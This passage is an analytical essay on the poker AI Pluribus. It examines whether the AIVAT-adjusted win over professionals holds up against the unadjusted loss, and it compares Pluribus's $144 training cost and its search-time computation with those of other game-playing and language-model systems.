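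If the professionals had called all of Pluribus's bluffs, its expected AIVAT score would have fallen by exactly as much as its expected winnings. Paterson and Sanders misunderstand AIVAT when they write that it compares each action with what a theoretically perfect player would do, so that a correct bluff scores well even if it loses money.

### Before the adjustment, Pluribus had lost

The *Science* paper reports only the adjusted win rate for the five-human match. Before adjustment, Pluribus lost 70 mbb/game, with a standard error of 88, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026). Over 10,000 hands, that loss comes to 700 big blinds, or $70,000 in play money.

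This fits badly with how people described the match in 2019. Brown told Scientific American that the program "was making a lot of money" against humans, and Facebook AI wrote that it would have won about $5 per hand if each chip had been worth a dollar. The $5 is an estimate of what it would have won with average luck. At the same rate, it actually lost about $7 per hand in the five-human match.

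Still, the loss is very weak evidence of how well Pluribus plays. The unadjusted 95% interval runs from about −242 to +102 mbb/game, which includes the adjusted figure of 48. If Pluribus's true win rate were 48 mbb/game, it would do this badly or worse in about one match in eleven.

Without AIVAT, a measured win rate of 48 would reach the one-tailed threshold only in a match of about 91,000 hands. The standard error of 88 implies a standard deviation of about 8,800 mbb per hand, and 1.645 × 8,800 / √n must be no more than 48. At the pace of the original match, 91,000 hands would take 109 days. Even then, a program whose true win rate was 48 would pass only half the time, and an 80% chance of passing would require about 208,000 hands. Programs can easily play matches on this scale against each other. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) reports a match of 150,000 hands between two-player programs.

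Paterson and Sanders call the Pluribus result contentious because of the unadjusted loss, and they regard actual winnings as the only real measure of success. But they also write that 10,000 hands are too few for reliable conclusions, which need at least 50,000. In their own program's trial, results over 10,000-hand stretches varied by as much as 180 mbb/game. By their standards, the unadjusted result is not reliable evidence either way.

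AIVAT had turned losses into estimated wins before. The professional who did best against DeepStack, among those who completed their matches, beat it by 515 mbb/game in chips, but Burch and colleagues estimate that DeepStack was really ahead by 70, with a margin of error of 119. The claim that Pluribus won its match against five humans depends entirely on AIVAT, whereas DeepStack's overall result hardly depended on it. Moravčík and colleagues report that DeepStack won 492 mbb/game before the adjustment and 486 after it.

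Brown and Sandholm's table of the humans' individual results helps show where the bad luck was. They adjusted these results for the private cards everyone was dealt, using the blueprint to estimate what those cards were worth. Weighted by hands played, the adjusted results put the humans about 73 mbb/game ahead in total and Pluribus about 73 behind, almost the same as its unadjusted loss of 70. So by the blueprint's estimates, Pluribus did not get worse private cards than its opponents. The swing from −70 to +48 must come mostly from the shared cards, Pluribus's own random choices and the averaging over hands it might have held, and outsiders can't recalculate the last two.

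### Choosing the estimates after the match

AIVAT is unbiased only if the value estimates are fixed in advance. To show what can happen otherwise, Kim and Sandholm took the published hands from the five-human match and used an optimization program to choose the estimates that made the adjusted results vary as little as possible. In those adjusted results, Pluribus and all 13 humans each won more than 2,000 mbb/game, which is impossible because the players can only win money from each other.

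By choosing different estimates, they could then "prove" that each of the 14 players had won or that the same player had lost, with p-values below 10⁻⁶⁰ in both cases. Anyone who can adjust the estimates after seeing the hands can therefore get any result they want.

Kim and Sandholm say that they are not criticizing the 2019 paper and that "their results were correct". They add that they know of no published use of AIVAT that made this mistake. Estimates taken from the blueprint would have been safe because the blueprint was made before the match, but Brown and Sandholm do not say in their description of AIVAT where the estimates came from. Sandholm is an author of both papers, so the reassurance is not independent.

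An independent check would need the probability of every action Pluribus could have taken, with every hand it might have held. These are not public, and Kim and Sandholm write that they did not have them either. They could only adjust for the luck of the cards, using estimates they learned from the published hands:

| Method | Win rate (mbb/game) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
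| No adjustment | −70 | 88 | −242 to +102 |
| Cards only, simple linear estimates | −98 | 85 | −265 to +69 |
| Cards only, more flexible estimates | −25 | 99 | −219 to +169 |
| The same, giving more weight to hands with more certain estimates | −22 | 75 | −169 to +125 |
| Full AIVAT, from the 2019 paper | +48 | 25 | −1 to +97 |

The outside estimates are all negative, but they are not separate pieces of evidence against Pluribus because they come from the same 10,000 hands and leave most of the same luck in place. The interval for each estimate includes both zero and 48. Kim and Sandholm were testing statistical methods and say that a conclusion about Pluribus's strength would realistically require access to its strategies.

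### How convincing the evidence is

The five-human match is weak evidence by itself. Its two-sided 95% interval runs from −1.3 to 96.7 mbb/game, which just includes zero. Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test of only whether Pluribus was profitable, which is reasonable but makes significance easier to reach. The result is so close to the threshold that including the 13 extra hands would move the whole interval above zero. They were right to leave those hands out, since they had planned for 10,000.

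The solo matches are stronger evidence. The interval for Ferguson and Elias together runs from 3.5 to 61.9. Adding Loeliger and giving the three players equal weight lowers the average loss to 23 mbb/game, but it also lowers the standard error to about 10, so the result is still significant. Neither Ferguson nor Elias played in the five-human match, so the two experiments in the *Science* paper are nearly independent. Combining their results gives a one-tailed p-value of about 0.002.

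Pluribus therefore quite likely makes money against strong professionals, but how much is far less certain. The five-human match is compatible with a win rate anywhere from roughly zero to almost 100 mbb/game. It is also unclear whether Pluribus is better than the very best players, since Loeliger roughly broke even against it.

The calculations also treat every hand as an independent sample of the same contest, although people may change how they play as they learn. Facebook AI argues that thousands of hands over several days gave the professionals enough time to find weaknesses. This is reasonable for those who played most often, but eight of the 13 players in the five-human match played fewer than 5,000 hands. The professionals could easily have missed a weakness that takes months of study to find.

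### What outsiders can check

Brown and Sandholm did not release Pluribus's code. They explain that the risk of releasing it outweighed the benefits because people play poker for money. They also had a commercial interest, since both own shares in Strategic Machine and Strategy Robot. The two companies have exclusive licenses to earlier code from Sandholm's laboratory that makes up most of Pluribus.

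Pluribus's developers published pseudocode, a step-by-step outline, for the main algorithms in both the blueprint computation and the search. It includes many of the settings, such as the pruning threshold. But a programmer would still have to work out many details, including most of the raise sizes and the features that determine which hands are grouped together.

They also published the hands from the five-human match, including the private cards, and others have used them. *Standalone parser for the hands that pluribus played*, a small program on GitHub, converts the hands into the format of the poker site PokerStars. *Recording and Describing Poker Hands* (2023) uses all 10,000 hands to test an open file format. *Rational AI* (2021) compares how Pluribus and the humans responded to situations that tend to make people play irrationally, and notes that some of the player labels may be wrong.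 Anyone can add up the chips in these files to confirm that Pluribus lost, but confirming that it played better than its opponents requires probabilities that the files don't contain.

An independent reimplementation of Pluribus could provide another test of the methods, but more than seven years after the *Science* paper, nobody seems to have published one with a measured playing strength.

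## Working out the cost and what it shows

The $144 covers only the eight-day run that produced the final blueprint. Brown and Sandholm report that the run took 12,400 core hours on a 64-core server. A core hour is one processor core working for one hour, so 12,400 core hours on 64 cores is about 194 hours, or just over eight days, which agrees with the stated length of the run. The cost works out to 1.16 cents per core hour, or about 74 cents an hour for the whole server.

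This was a 2019 "spot" price, the discounted rate at which cloud companies rent out idle machines on the condition that they can take them back at short notice. A guaranteed machine for eight days would have cost more, perhaps several times more. Facebook AI leaves out this detail and writes that the run would cost less than $150 at "typical" cloud rates.

The $144 is what a cloud customer would have paid for the computing time, though nobody actually paid it. Brown and Sandholm used Bridges, a supercomputer at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC). The center provided the time through a peer-reviewed allocation, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019).

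### What the price leaves out

Facebook paid the players $56,000 in all, almost 390 times what it cost to train the blueprint, not counting anything Loeliger received.

Pluribus also had earlier versions, but Brown and Sandholm don't report how many. The number probably matters little, since even twenty earlier runs of the same size would have cost only $2,880.

Labor is a much bigger omission. Most of the code came from Sandholm's laboratory, where researchers had worked on computer poker for more than 16 years. Anyone without that code would have had to write it first, and a few weeks of a programmer's salary would be many times the $144 computing bill.

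The computing during matches was cheap. Pluribus took about 20 seconds per hand on 28 cores when it played against copies of itself. At that rate, all 25,000 hands it played against professionals would take about 3,900 core hours, or $45 at the same price per core hour. The real cost would be higher if the machines sat idle while the humans were thinking.

Training Pluribus again would have cost roughly $144 for someone who already had the finished program. That figure is a reasonable measure of how much computation the method needs, but not of what it cost to develop.

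### Training compared with training

Facebook AI contrasts its figure with the "millions of dollars" that other AI milestones required. Earlier poker programs are a closer comparison. The last column below gives the cost of each program at Pluribus's price of 1.16 cents per core hour.

| Program | Players | Core hours of training | Compared with Pluribus | Price at 1.16 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
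| Libratus | 2 | about 15,000,000 | 1,210 times | $174,000 |
| Baby Tartanian8 | 2 | about 2,000,000 | 161 times | $23,000 |
| DeepStack | 2 | over 1,000,000 | over 81 times | over $11,600 |
| Slumbot | 2 | about 250,000 | 20 times | $2,900 |
| Pluribus | 6 | 12,400 | 1 | $144 |
| Modicum | 2 | 700 | 0.06 times | $8 |

The Libratus figure comes from Carnegie Mellon University, and those for the other two-player programs come from Brown and colleagues. The prices are rough. Baby Tartanian8, for example, needed 18 terabytes of memory, and machines that large cost more per core hour. Still, even Libratus would probably have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars rather than millions.

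PSC's *Life Isn't Chess* says that Libratus used around 15 million core hours over two months to develop its strategies, and Carnegie Mellon University uses almost the same words. Neither says whether this includes experiments and test runs. If it does, the ratio of 1,210 is too high, because the Pluribus total covers only the final run. But Brown and colleagues write that Libratus's precomputed strategy alone took millions of core hours, and even two million would be about 160 times what Pluribus used.

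Much of the difference comes from how detailed the two blueprints were. Libratus usually relied on its blueprint for the first half of each hand. For the third betting round, Libratus's blueprint sorted the possible hands into 2.5 million buckets, while Pluribus's used 200 and left the detail to search.

Brown and Sandholm also kept the Pluribus blueprint small so that a compressed version would fit on a machine with 128 GB of memory during matches. They say that more memory and computation would have produced a better strategy. The designers could therefore usefully have spent more than $144, and a strong program could also cost less.

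Poker programs could already be trained with little computing power before Pluribus. Modicum, the earlier test of depth-limited search, needed only 700 core hours and 16 GB of memory to train, yet it narrowly beat Baby Tartanian8, which had used almost 3,000 times as many core hours. Brown and colleagues thought Modicum was probably weaker than Libratus, and they reported no matches against professionals. Pluribus then showed that methods needing similarly little computing power could beat professionals, and in six-player games.

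### Play compared with play

The computing power that a program uses during a match is a separate quantity.

| Program | Game and year | Hardware during play |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Chess, 1997 | 480 custom chips |
| AlphaGo | Go, 2016 | 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs |
| Libratus | Two-player poker, 2017 | 100 CPUs (1,400 cores) |
| Modicum | Two-player poker, 2018 | One CPU (4 cores) |
| Pluribus | Six-player poker, 2019 | Two CPUs (28 cores) |

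The Decoder's *Why Facebook's poker AI is a big step for artificial intelligence* mistakenly compares Pluribus's training server with the 1,920 CPUs (ordinary processors) and 280 GPUs (chips that do many calculations in parallel) that it says were used to train AlphaGo. AlphaGo used those machines to play Lee Sedol, so they should be compared with the two CPUs Pluribus used to play.

Other accounts get Pluribus's own figures wrong. The Fortune article *A New A.I. Is Running the Table Against Poker Pros* (Kahn, 2019) gives 128,400 core hours, which would have kept a 64-core server busy for 84 days. The extra digit is probably a typing error. Kahn also compares the training server's 512 GB of memory to that of a souped-up gaming laptop, and the newsletter *Upping the Ante* says Pluribus was trained on an off-the-shelf laptop. PSC put the memory of a high-end laptop at about 30 GB.

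The opposite mistake appears in the research literature. In *PokerGPT*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2024) write that Pluribus used 12,800 CPU cores and 12.5 terabytes of memory for eight days. That would be about 2.5 million core hours, 200 times the real figure. They may have mistaken core hours for cores. They also call Pluribus "computationally expensive and memory-intensive", and *SpinGPT* says that computing its strategy took "substantial resources", without giving a number.

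Pluribus needed more memory than a personal computer has, and a single search could take up to 33 seconds. But its training was cheap compared with that of almost every earlier program in the table. *SpinGPT*'s training took only about 20 hours on one GPU, but it started from a language model with 8 billion parameters that Meta had already trained. Like the $144 for Pluribus, the 20-hour figure leaves out the earlier work that made the training possible.

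### Does progress in AI need massive computation?

Two influential texts from just before Pluribus suggested that it does. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) calculated that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. If that continued, groups without millions of dollars would soon be unable to compete at the frontier.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a more general argument in the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. The essay's main conclusion from 70 years of research is that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", a line Brown quotes in the lecture slides *RL for LLMs* (2026). Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows.

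Facebook AI presented Pluribus as an answer to the worry that large, rich teams would dominate research, calling it "powerful evidence" that new approaches could drive cutting-edge work with modest resources. The Decoder also concluded that developers without billions of dollars could still contribute to progress, and *Upping the Ante* said the savings on computing were as impressive as the winnings. Kahn suggested that programs for advising people under uncertainty might be cheaper to build than previously assumed. Brown told PSC that some experts had expected six-player poker to be too expensive, and added, "I don't think anybody thought it would be that cheap."

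Pluribus refutes the claim that every AI milestone needs massive computation, but neither OpenAI nor Sutton made that claim. OpenAI described the largest training runs, which can keep growing even if a poker program is cheap to train. Sutton's argument fits Pluribus fairly well, because the program learned by self-play and improved its strategy by search, with little human poker knowledge beyond the hand-picked raise sizes and the features used to group hands. Its designers said it would have played better with more computation.

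The argument is also weaker than it first appears because Pluribus built on earlier work. Brown and Sandholm had already built Libratus, which used about 15 million core hours, and had learned a lot from that project. Modest resources were enough for Pluribus itself, but it is much less clear that they would have been enough for all the work that led to it.

### Later programs that were also cheap

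Better evidence for Facebook AI's view came from Stratego, a two-player board game in which each side hides the identities of its 40 pieces. The pieces can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways, compared with 1,326 possible private hands in hold'em. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program, Ataraxos, that beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player of all time, with 15 wins, one loss and four draws.

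Training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars. The main run used 16 H100 GPUs for a week, and training a second network, which predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, took four H100s another four days. An earlier industrial project spent millions of dollars on computation without reaching the level of the best humans. The main Ataraxos run cost about 1/500 as much and used 1/30 as many practice games.

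These two ratios imply that each practice game also became about 17 times cheaper, partly because the team wrote a simulator that runs on GPUs and carries out millions of moves per second. The rest of the saving came from learning more from each game. Ataraxos is stronger evidence than Pluribus that modest resources can be enough, because it succeeded cheaply where an expensive attempt had failed.

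*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports a similar result for an online war game. Players see only their own territory and the squares next to it, and they win by finding and capturing the opponent's general. The program trained for seven days on four GPUs, using some techniques from Ataraxos and no human games.

It then finished first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public two-player ladder. It won 189 games and lost 67 against the player the community regards as the best ever. It needed only a laptop CPU during play. Straka and colleagues also released their training code and simulator, so other researchers can check its strength and cost, which they can't do with Pluribus.

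A dollar buys far more computation on these GPUs than it did in 2019, so better hardware explains part of the low cost. Straka and colleagues write that their simple method works "given enough compute". Still, a university group can afford these sums.

### Why games are a favorable case

Poker, Stratego and Generals.io all have exact rules and a clear score, so a computer can simulate them perfectly and play as many practice games as needed. Ataraxos finished 163 million games in its main training run. Sokota and colleagues limit their conclusion to problems for which people can build "fast, accurate simulators".

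Many of the uses that Pluribus's developers hoped for don't meet this condition. Carnegie Mellon and PSC mention business negotiations and medical treatment, where nobody has a perfect simulator of the other party or the patient. Facebook AI adds that the approach may fail when players can communicate and collude, which poker largely prevents. The low cost of self-play in poker is weak evidence that such problems will be cheap to solve.

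General-purpose AI has developed in the opposite direction since 2019. In his slides, Brown attributes the progress since then "primarily" to scaling data and computation, and says that training costs grew rapidly. Pluribus was therefore a poor guide to where the main advances would come from. The trend is still consistent with the results from games, because a language model has to handle a huge range of tasks while Pluribus can do only one.

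Broad training doesn't automatically make a language model good at poker. *SpinGPT* reported in 2025 that even frontier models couldn't play competently when given only instructions, perhaps because their training data contained few records of good poker. Models have improved a lot since then, so they may now be able to.

Specialized training already helped a lot. After ten hours of training on a professional's decisions, the first version of SpinGPT beat Slumbot by 13.4 big blinds per 100 hands. The 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 26.3, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain. The program also needed a hand-written rule to stop it going all-in too often, because its training games used much smaller stacks.

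### Twenty seconds of search

Brown, who now works at OpenAI, has said in later talks that letting a poker program compute for about 20 seconds helped as much as making its model roughly 100,000 times larger. His claim is about test-time compute, the computation a system uses while playing or answering rather than during training.

Brown's claim compares search with a larger model. Pluribus averaged 20 seconds per hand, and its depth-limited search reduced the computation needed by an estimated factor of at least 100,000, but that estimate compares two kinds of search.

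The claim most likely comes from the research that led to Libratus. Brown's slide on planning in poker shows results from a "medium-sized poker game" and cites the 2017 paper on safe and nested subgame solving. The slide comes between the 2015 match against professionals, which the earlier Carnegie Mellon program Claudico lost by 91 mbb/game, and the 2017 match, which Libratus won.

In one test that Brown and Sandholm report in that paper, search with 200 buckets reduced a perfect opponent's winnings to 66 mbb/game, while 30,000 buckets without search reduced them to 41. Search therefore helped less in this test than increasing the number of buckets 150-fold. A factor of 100,000 would have to come from a different test, from extrapolating beyond the sizes tested, or from also counting longer training.

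It is clearer that search helps a great deal. In full two-player hold'em, Libratus's blueprint alone lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 8 mbb/game, with a margin of error of 15. With the search it used against professionals, Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63 mbb/game, with a margin of error of 28.

Poker is evidence for using more computation as well as for using less. Pluribus could train cheaply because it left part of the work for during play, and it has to do that work again in every hand. At 20 seconds on 28 cores, a hand takes about 0.16 core hours, so after roughly 80,000 hands Pluribus would have used more computation for playing than for training. A company that ran it on a busy poker site would soon spend far more on play than the $144 spent on training.

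Brown has since applied the same idea to language models. In a 2023 interview with Imbue, an AI company, he observed that researchers were scaling up training while the cost of producing an answer stayed fixed. OpenAI's later reasoning models changed this by working on a problem before answering. According to Brown's slides, the first, o1, worked for seconds and its successor, o3, for minutes, while systems built around today's models can work for days or weeks.

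More thinking time can't completely replace training. Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, notes on a 2025 interview with Brown, equates a unit of test-time compute with a model 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. But it adds that this kind of reasoning became possible only after GPT-4. Pluribus similarly depended on training, because its search could not work without the blueprint.
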